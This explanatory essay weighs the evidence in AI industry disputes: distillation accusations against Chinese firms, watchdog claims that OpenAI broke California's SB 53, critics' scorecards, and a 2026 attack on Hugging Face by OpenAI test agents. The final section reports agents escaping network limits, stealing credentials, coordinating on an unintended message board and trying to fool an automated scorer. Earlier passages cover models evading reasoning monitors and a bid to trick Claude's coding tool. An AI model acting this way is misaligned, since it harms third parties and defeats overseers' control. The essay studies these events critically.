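The companies' silence is harder to interpret. An innocent company would have to prove that nobody on its staff had used Claude in this way through any reseller, which no single document could show, whereas a developer falsely accused of skipping a test could publish the test log. Its lawyers might also advise it to say nothing while American officials were threatening sanctions. Still, a company could have denied the charge in specific terms or offered an outside auditor access to its training data. As far as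 The Next Web could find, none did so publicly in reply to the American government's accusations.

#### Whether others confirmed it

Other American developers made similar complaints. Earlier in February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek and others were distilling its models. According to Just Security, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google said that private companies and state-aligned groups had run campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini models, Fox News reported.

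Each company examined its own traffic, so their reports are more independent than three articles about Anthropic's post would be. OpenAI's statement supports the charge against DeepSeek, though it concerns a different model. Google's report supports the claim that such campaigns exist, but it is very weak evidence about any one of the three Chinese companies. The three accusers also share a commercial interest, and companies that exchange technical indicators may suspect the same culprits as a result.

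The American government then made the accusation too. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported an April warning from Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official. TechRadar describes a State Department cable that told diplomats to raise the matter abroad and mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July Kratsios wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had copied Fable, according to TVB's *Chinese embassy refutes US claim Moonshot steals from Anthropic model*. None of these statements came with evidence that outsiders could examine.

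The fullest version of the allegations came on 8 September 2026 in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic had named, and listed the American models they said each had copied. They added details that Anthropic had not published in February, such as an attempt by MiniMax to trick Claude's coding tool into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

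The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and could have its own evidence. But the agencies don't say how they reached their conclusions about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and Anthropic had announced in February that it was passing its indicators to the authorities. The advisory could therefore be based on independent evidence or only on Anthropic's.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a reader is already 80 per cent confident that the accusation is true. If the agencies have independent evidence, they would issue the advisory in 50 per cent of cases where the accusation is true and 5 per cent where it is false. The advisory would then raise the reader's confidence to 98 per cent. If the agencies only pass on what Anthropic told them, they would issue it in 50 per cent of cases whether or not the accusation is true, and the reader's confidence would stay at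 80 per cent. A reader who thinks it equally likely that the agencies have independent evidence or are only repeating Anthropic's account would end at about 88 per cent. Agencies that only reviewed Anthropic's logs would still add something if their analysts looked for mistakes, but the agencies do not say that they did.

One passage gives reason to doubt that the agencies checked the details carefully. They list American models that they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Two of the listed models came out after that period: OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had released R1 early in 2025, as the agencies note. It kept updating its models, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns under one set of dates. The general charge does not depend on exact dates, but the error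 suggests that readers should not rely on the list to establish which model DeepSeek copied for which purpose.

The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. This is an even stronger version of the claim that Anthropic's logs could not support. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February seem a small basis for it, although the agencies were also counting copying from other developers. The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that they described the campaigns as taking place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not claim that the government directed them. The American government had its own interests in the matter, since it was considering sanctions and preparing for a summit with China at which AI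 was on the agenda.

Anthropic published larger figures in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports more than 151 million exchanges by accounts associated with the Chinese company Alibaba from May to July, and more than 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. If the attributions are right, DeepSeek's copying had grown enormously. But these figures come from the same company and the same kind of private log as the February figures, so they cannot confirm the method behind the earlier ones.

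An auditor acceptable to both sides could examine a sample of the accounts, with customers' details protected, and report how many Anthropic had attributed correctly. The wider claim about the source of Chinese progress may be testable without anyone's logs. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data copiers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the Chinese developers depended on Claude and could not switch to another American model, their next models should improve more slowly. If they keep improving at the same pace, either the safeguards work less well than Anthropic says or the copying mattered less than it claimed in February.

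## Advocacy groups' allegations from public documents

Advocacy groups mostly rely on documents that anyone can download, unlike Anthropic's logs, which outsiders could not examine. The Midas Project, a self-described watchdog nonprofit, twice accused OpenAI in 2026 of breaking SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Both times it compared the rules in OpenAI's published frameworks with what the company had published about particular models.

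Under SB 53, a framework has to explain how the developer will prevent catastrophic risks. The developer may change the framework but may not mislead the public about whether it has complied with it. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. An advocacy group can therefore point out an apparent breach but cannot obtain a ruling on it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

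OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which means roughly that it might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or find serious weaknesses in software by itself. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its framework requires at that level. These safeguards protect against a model that works against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

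OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risks of each capability level in one column of a table and the safeguards in another. The two sides disagree about whether a condition in the risk column also limits the safeguards.

| Where the wording appears | What it says about High cybersecurity capability |
|---|---|
| Framework, risk column | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could stop it tracking other risks |
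| Framework, safeguards column | Misalignment safeguards are necessary "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy |
| System card for GPT-5.3-Codex | Such safeguards are necessary when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so on the company's reading the model did not need the safeguards.

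The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because the safeguards column limits some protections to "external deployment" and others to "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI evidently put conditions in that column when it wanted them.

OpenAI's reading also has some support. The only danger in the table that misalignment safeguards would obviously address is the one that arises with long-range autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it plans to respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any of the main risk categories. That requirement could cover every High model, or it could cover only those that also have long-range autonomy, because OpenAI lists it as a response to that ability.

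OpenAI conceded part of the point in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), writing that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that High models always need these safeguards. The admission was awkward for OpenAI, so it is good evidence that the Midas Project's reading was at least reasonable. OpenAI's account of what it had originally meant is weaker evidence, because it was published with the release and OpenAI would have had reason to offer the same account if it had noticed the problem too late to fix it. A note from 2025 explaining the intended meaning, written before anyone knew which models would be affected, would be far more convincing.

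Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, another advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. He accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The claim that OpenAI had not updated the plan is easy to check, because the framework in force dated from April 2025 and OpenAI promised in the system card to clarify its meaning in future versions. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the lapse "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

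In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project's own publication, Gallagher notes that two outsiders, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, also found the wording unambiguous. Their agreement shows that people outside the group interpreted the wording the same way, but it adds less than agreement between separate witnesses to an event, because they were all reading the same text.

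#### What OpenAI's own report settles

An accuser would normally need a leak to show that a company's internal safeguards fell short, but OpenAI described its own publicly. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not check the models' actions as they happened. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring therefore did not protect against harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report". If the framework did require misalignment safeguards for this model, the company's own account suggests it did not meet the requirement.

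Even on OpenAI's reading, the company complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" it in proxy evaluations, which are tests of related abilities, and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and other results in the system card point in both directions:

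- The model succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI wrote that its work across these scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- Testers from the US government saw it continue to make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours.
- It solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out attacks with several stages.

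The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That gives some reason for doubt, but a model can lead a benchmark and still be unable to carry out a cyberattack alone.

OpenAI also treated similar uncertainties differently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but it took the lack of clear evidence of long-range autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The two abilities overlap, since a model can count as High by automating a cyberattack from beginning to end. If OpenAI could not rule that out, it is hard to see how it could be confident that the model could not carry out an attack without human direction.

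The chance that OpenAI broke the rule depends heavily on how the rule's wording is read, as some made-up figures illustrate. Suppose a reader is 70 per cent confident in the Midas Project's reading, and 92 per cent confident that OpenAI used the model on a large scale internally without adequate safeguards. The reader also sees a 20 per cent chance that the model had long-range autonomy, in which case the rule would apply on either reading. The chance of a breach is then about 70 per cent. If the reader is only 40 per cent confident in the Midas Project's reading, it falls to about 48 per cent.

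Fortune updated Nolan's article on the day it appeared. It moved up OpenAI's statement that it was complying with the law, changed the headline to show that the company disputed the allegation, and explained the purpose of the note in the system card. Fortune withdrew none of the Midas Project's factual claims, but readers who saw only the earlier headline might have missed that OpenAI disputed the allegation.

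The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards. The attack makes those safeguards look more important, but it involved later models and cannot show what a table written in 2025 required.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its official framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. For three of them, it describes capability tiers numbered one to three.

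In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year by not publishing these tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The system cards also had no sections for the four categories. Anyone can check this by searching the three documents. OpenAI did not claim in its reply to Fortune that the tiers were there.

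It is less clear whether OpenAI had promised to publish them. Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each category, but its wording is looser. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to "publish details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches. Those details may or may not include the tier. The framework contains no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could hardly have published one.

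SB 53 itself gives the accusation more support. It requires large developers to summarise the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, and the results, in the report they publish with a new model. OpenAI could argue that a summary of the results doesn't have to mention tiers. Publishing no summary for a whole category of risk would be harder to defend.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices matched the regulations. This is a good answer for some of the risks. The older framework's High and Critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons are almost identical to tiers two and three. OpenAI had publicly classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so a reader can work out that the missing tier would be three.

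It is not a good answer for loss of control, because the older framework has no matching category. OpenAI does test for some of the abilities involved. One sign of tier two for loss of control is an ability to reliably evade monitoring of written reasoning. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model to break security and safety restrictions. These findings don't show whether OpenAI put Astra in tier one or tier two, or whether it decided at all.

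The allegation is therefore strongest if narrowed to loss of control. Even there, OpenAI could point out that it describes most of these tiers as exploratory. But OpenAI also states in the framework, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control.

| Allegation | What a reader can check in minutes | What turns on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
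| Missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | The safeguards column has no condition about autonomy, and OpenAI calls its monitoring inadequate for a safeguards report | Whether the condition in the risk column applies, and whether the model had long-range autonomy |
| Missing risk tiers | The framework describes tiers for three risks, and the system cards assign none | Whether "details of these assessments" include tiers, and whether other test results are a sufficient summary |

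Finding the same omission in three system cards does not make the accusation three times as likely to be right, because all three cases depend on OpenAI's reading of its framework. All three cards comply if that reading is correct, but all three may be violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, if it is wrong.

### What California has done

As of mid-November 2026, the California attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced no action on either of the Midas Project's claims. In February his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so readers can infer little about the merits from its silence.

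Bonta did act on the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that his office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 1 October. The state sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of failing "to comply with its own internal policies". This resembles the Midas Project's charge, but it concerns the safety of OpenAI's testing rather than the wording of a system card.

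California sued OpenAI under older laws, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

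We cannot infer that Bonta thinks OpenAI obeyed SB 53, because a prosecutor could reasonably prefer laws that clearly cover what happened. The agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, while OpenAI applies its official framework mainly to models it has released. OpenAI also seems to have seen a gap in the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the attack, the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing.

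The lawsuit also does not confirm the Midas Project's claims. The attorney general can demand documents that an advocacy group cannot, but *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office complained OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of target, but it does not show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

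### Late reports and broken thresholds

Complaints about other developers show how much the wording of a promise affects whether outsiders can prove a breach. In August 2025, PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians. It accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, including one to be open about safety testing. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until about three weeks later.

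Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks. It had earlier described the March version as experimental and said it would publish a report when the model became generally available. Readers can check the dates without relying on PauseAI. The dispute is over whether a version the public can use counts as a release if the company calls it experimental. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing a report. The signatures show that the complaint had political support, but few if any of the parliamentarians could have known more about Google's testing than other readers of the published documents.

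Gallagher describes a similar case from February 2026. Google promises in its framework to re-evaluate a model after an update that brings "a material increase in performance". That month it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on a symbolic reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said the earlier ones applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report.

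Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing and the large improvement make this plausible but don't prove it, since a model can also improve when given more time to reason before answering. The increase in performance looks material in the ordinary sense of the word, but only Google's records could show whether it did the tests.

Numerical commitments leave less room for dispute. In August 2025 xAI published a framework with a rule against deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50 per cent on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. A reader who finds no such exception in the framework can reject that defence without knowing how the model works.

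The critic's figures are worth checking even here. Gallagher writes that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate" of 49 per cent, just below the threshold. But a model that was honest only 49 per cent of the time could have lied in more than half its answers, which would put it over the threshold. She probably meant that it lied 49 per cent of the time. The slip does not affect her main point about Grok Code Fast 1, and anyone can correct it from xAI's report.

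Gallagher's article criticises four companies and mentions few promises they kept, so it cannot show how often developers break their rules. Checking every numerical threshold in a company's framework against all its system cards would give a fairer picture.

Making promises legally binding may also encourage companies to write vaguer ones. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its more detailed policy as a voluntary document. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic said that the old version of that policy created "enormous" pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account deserves some weight because it is unflattering to his employer. If a company replaces firm promises with phrases such as "where appropriate", critics will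 find fewer clear breaches even if its conduct gets worse.

### How scorecards turn judgements into numbers

Some critics grade companies instead of accusing them of a particular breach. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and addresses risks, and who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

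These marks measure what companies promise on paper, so they don't show that Anthropic is about a third as safe as it should be. A company can score well and break its promises, or score badly and be careful in practice. The criteria also come from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, so a newer industry would probably score badly even if its frameworks were good by its own standards. The study acknowledges that such low scores may be natural.

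The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a single mark can depend on the grader's judgement. Suppose one criterion is whether a framework states clearly which safeguards each level of danger requires. A grader who read only the safeguards column of OpenAI's table might award full marks, while one who had read OpenAI's later admission that the wording was ambiguous might award half. If all 65 criteria counted equally, the choice would change OpenAI's total by less than one percentage point, but a few such choices in the same direction could change the order of companies with similar scores.

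Weights can matter much more. Suppose a company scores 60 per cent on assigning responsibility for risk and 10 per cent in each of the other three areas. If responsibility counts for a tenth of the total, the company scores 15 per cent, which is below the study's median. If it counts for two-fifths, the company scores 30 per cent and comes close to the top. Neither choice is dishonest. Someone who thinks accidents mostly happen because nobody was in charge would choose the second. A reader needs the weights, not only the critic's final score, to recalculate the result with different ones.

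Campaigners have still more freedom when they write a scorecard. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in late 2026, assesses OpenAI a year after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to let it restructure. Under that agreement, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the new for-profit company. The scorecard's verdict on the Foundation's board is that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent".

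Both halves of that verdict rest on facts that are easy to check. OpenAI had a year to add one director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. But only two of the 11 directors now sit on the nonprofit's board alone. If meeting the deadline earns 100 points and the proportion of nonprofit-only directors earns 18, the grade depends entirely on how much each counts, and the weights in the table are invented.

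| Weight on meeting the agreement | Weight on separate directors | Grade out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 84 |
| 50% | 50% | 59 |
| 20% | 80% | 35 |

The grades depend on the scale as well as the weights. A critic who thought six separate directors, a bare majority, were enough would award 33 points for two instead of 18, which would raise every grade in the table. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably prefer the top row, since the company did what the agreement required. The scorecard puts more emphasis on whether the board can put the nonprofit's mission before profit, which probably favors the bottom row.

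The scorecard's wording is slanted in places. It says the appointment came "at the last minute", although six weeks remained. It also claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety groups since the restructuring, but then says this took roughly two years. OpenAI closed two of the four, its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, in 2024, before the year under review began. Counting only that year would halve the figure, though losing two safety teams in a year might still deserve a poor grade.

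The evidence behind the verdicts is also uneven. The evidence cited for Sam Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI includes news reports and a court filing, while the link for the closure of the four safety teams goes to a careers website. A single grade hides such differences, so it is better to look up the evidence for whichever verdict matters most than to quote the grade.

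### Who pays the critics and their opponents

OpenAI has questioned its critics' motives too. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, partly to find out whether Musk was funding them. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and that it was reasonable to ask who was behind the group.

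The groups replied that Musk did not fund them, and objected to how much other information OpenAI had requested. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home, and that the company wanted his private messages about SB 53, which was then still a bill. Johnston said OpenAI had asked the Midas Project about its conversations with journalists, politicians and former employees. Knowing who funds an organisation helps in judging its motives, but a list of the journalists it has spoken to would do little to show whether Musk was funding it. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said that doing so might put his career at risk. His comment was against his own interest, but it was a judgement about OpenAI's conduct, not evidence about the groups' funding.

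There is no public evidence that Musk funded Encode or the Midas Project. The Midas Project later published an article criticizing xAI, Musk's own company, for exceeding a numerical limit. That criticism is at least as damaging as anything the group alleged about OpenAI, and a group that secretly depended on Musk would be unlikely to publish it. This gives some reason to doubt that he funded the group, but the article appeared after the subpoenas, when the group had an extra reason to show its independence.

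Even proof of a payment would have had little effect on the two allegations about SB 53, because Musk's money could not change the safeguards column in OpenAI's table or add risk tiers to its system cards. Such a payment could affect which companies a group investigates and how harshly it describes its findings. The subpoenas may have had a similar effect, since they gave both groups a grievance against OpenAI before the groups accused it in 2026.

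Opponents of regulation have their own backers. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the donors who committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. Advertisements from an affiliated group attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a software company he said he had left because he objected to some of its work. OpenAI distanced itself from the fund and described Brockman's donation as personal.

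That distinction matters for deciding who is responsible, since a company does not control everything its president does with his own money. It matters less for judging motive, because Brockman's wealth depends heavily on OpenAI. AI companies have also funded the other side of the argument. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger rules for AI. A reader who dismisses the Midas Project because of a rumoured donor would also have to dismiss much of what both political campaigns say about AI, since the evidence of who funds them is much stronger. Asking each group for the document behind its claim would be more useful.

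## Corroboration in the case of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but some got access to it, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took login credentials and private code. About 700 agents joined the attack, coordinating through a message board that OpenAI had not intended them to have.

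Over the next six weeks, companies, journalists, officials and researchers published accounts of the attack. Some had separate evidence, and others repeated earlier accounts.

### The accounts in order

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, without naming OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own. Three days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), based largely on unnamed sources, included several claims that OpenAI had not made.

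The attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, then wrote to Sam Altman in a letter dated 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI staff described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference.

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. The same day, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), published a summary under the same title the next day. The summary and the joint report cover the same work, so they count as one source.

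### Two sets of records

The best corroborated claim is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own records before OpenAI knew it was involved. OpenAI says its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the break-in, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

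Each company had therefore found the same unusual details before they compared notes, which would be very unlikely if they were investigating different attacks. OpenAI is the source for this match, but Hugging Face could have contradicted it, and OpenAI had no reason to take the blame for somebody else's attack.

Hugging Face's later statements are less independent of OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it was contributing to Hugging Face's technical account of the attack. When the two companies agree on a detail after that, one may have learned it from the other.

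### What unnamed people told Reuters

Reuters usually reported how many people made each claim. Three people said that, before the attack, an agent had left notes explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. One of the three said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Four people said the company ran so many tests at once that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Others said OpenAI had not realised its agent was responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

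Readers can't add these numbers together, because the same person may belong to several of the groups. They also can't tell whether the three people who described the notes each saw them or heard about them from the same source. Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman had the same weakness, since much of it came from one colleague.

Other outlets soon carried the story. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* and Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* both credited Reuters, so an attentive reader could see that they were relaying its report. The experiment with articles about Japan's economy suggests that many readers would still have found the claims more convincing after seeing them several times.

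Sometimes a second outlet checks a claim with the person who made it. Akshat Bubna, the chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal Labs, told Reuters that the agents had also hacked one of his customers. He then confirmed this to Axios, according to its article *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The second conversation makes a misquotation unlikely, but Bubna is still one source. His account deserves considerable weight because he gave his name and was in a position to know what happened on his company's service.

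### Fifteen signatures and no new witness

The attorneys general wrote that their account was "based on public reporting". They linked to Reuters and other news outlets, to OpenAI's admission and to Hugging Face's technical account. They did not claim to have interviewed anyone or seen any internal document.

The letter from the attorneys general shows how a claim can appear to gain support when it is repeated. Reuters had attributed the claim about disconnected monitoring to "one of the people", but the attorneys general quoted the sentence without those words. They also left out Reuters' warning that it could not establish whether the earlier incidents were related to the attack. They presented the notes and the disconnected monitoring as "red flags" showing that OpenAI had been "on notice" of the danger.

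The letter did not attribute its claims consistently. It kept the words "four people familiar with OpenAI's model-training practices" when quoting the claim about overloaded employees. Someone reading only the letter would therefore know that this claim came from unnamed people, but might take the claim about monitoring for an established fact.

It was reasonable for the attorneys general to cite unproven claims, because they wanted OpenAI to preserve documents, and investigators have to request that before they know what the documents contain. But Reuters had already published the sentence about monitoring, so they could have quoted it whether or not it was true, and their 15 signatures add no evidence for it. Citing their letter as confirmation of Reuters' story would be circular reporting.

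### What the August reports confirmed

The table compares the main claims with what OpenAI and the outside investigators published on 26 August.

| Claim | Who made it first | What the August reports add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Unnamed people, to Reuters | OpenAI confirmed it |
| An agent left notes on escaping OpenAI's constraints | Three unnamed people, to Reuters | OpenAI confirmed that agents left such notes, but described them mainly as messages to other agents |
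| Monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests | One of those three people | Neither report addresses it |
| Employees struggled to keep up with the data from tests | Four unnamed people, to Reuters | Neither report addresses it directly |
| The agents attacked Hugging Face to steal test answers | OpenAI | METR and Redwood found that most wanted to learn how the test was scored |

#### Late detection

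The unnamed people described how OpenAI found out about the attack more accurately than the company's admission of 21 July, which had given a more flattering impression. After describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to its technical report, the alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected that activity to the attack the next day, with help from Hugging Face.

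An OpenAI spokeswoman had told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies", but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. The technical report differs from the story on small points. For example, Reuters put the companies' first communication about the attack at around 20 July, while OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. A company can truthfully complain of inaccuracies like this without disputing the main accusation.

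OpenAI also admitted to warnings that the Reuters story had not mentioned. On 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to agents in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July another alert led staff to discover that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal system, and the company later established that its agents had done so. It made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

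These admissions went against OpenAI's own interest, and OpenAI had the records. The attorneys general had charged that the company had been on notice, and the admissions support that charge much better than anything in their letter did. The attorneys general were right, but the good evidence appeared three weeks after they wrote.

#### The notes

Reuters' sources described notes that an agent had left "apparently for future versions of itself". By the time of the Black Hat talk, OpenAI was describing a message board where many agents traded information, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The technical report dates the first message to 12 May. By 26 June the agents were explicitly sharing a way around the network restrictions.

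The unnamed people were therefore right about the notes but probably wrong, or only partly right, about whom the notes were for. OpenAI says that agents sometimes wrote notes as a form of memory, so the original description may have fitted some of the notes.

The technical report also supplied the link that Reuters could not establish. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack while an earlier message board was in use, and it thinks this training probably made the agents more likely to set up another one in July.

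#### Disconnected monitoring

Neither report confirms or denies that monitoring had been disconnected. OpenAI concedes that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on coding work inside the company, not on research tests. That is a different failing from disconnecting monitoring that was already in place. METR and Redwood could not check the allegation, because they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

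It is also unclear from Reuters' sentence whether the agents or employees disconnected the monitoring. If the agents did it, they were evading control, but employees may have been careless or had an ordinary technical reason.

The claim still rests on one unnamed person's word. That person is slightly more credible than in July, having been one of the three who were largely right about the notes. OpenAI's silence adds little support. The company had an obvious opportunity to deny a claim that 15 attorneys general had repeated, but it did not respond to the press reports one by one.

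#### The answer key

The claim that needed the most correction came from OpenAI. On 21 July it wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, and the attorneys general repeated that the models had wanted to "steal an answer key". METR and Redwood found that the agents had learned to produce the answers days before the attack. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and most of them wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

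The original claim was partly true. The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. About 60 focused mainly on the scorer, and about 30 on solutions or other agents' records. An AI model sorted the agents, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. In the report it published the same day, OpenAI still described the agents as trying to steal solutions.

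By early August, the answer-key story had appeared in OpenAI's statement, news articles and an official letter, but all of them relied on the company's first reading of its records. Because the admission damaged OpenAI, it was good evidence that the company's agents had carried out the attack. It was weaker evidence of why they did so, because OpenAI had worked that out in a day or two, and METR and Redwood later had far more time to study the question.

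### What this suggests about the insiders

Unnamed sources proved reliable in this case. In addition to the claims in the Reuters story, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a single unnamed source who said the agents had reached a system connected with CyberGym, the project behind the test they were taking. OpenAI confirmed this in August.

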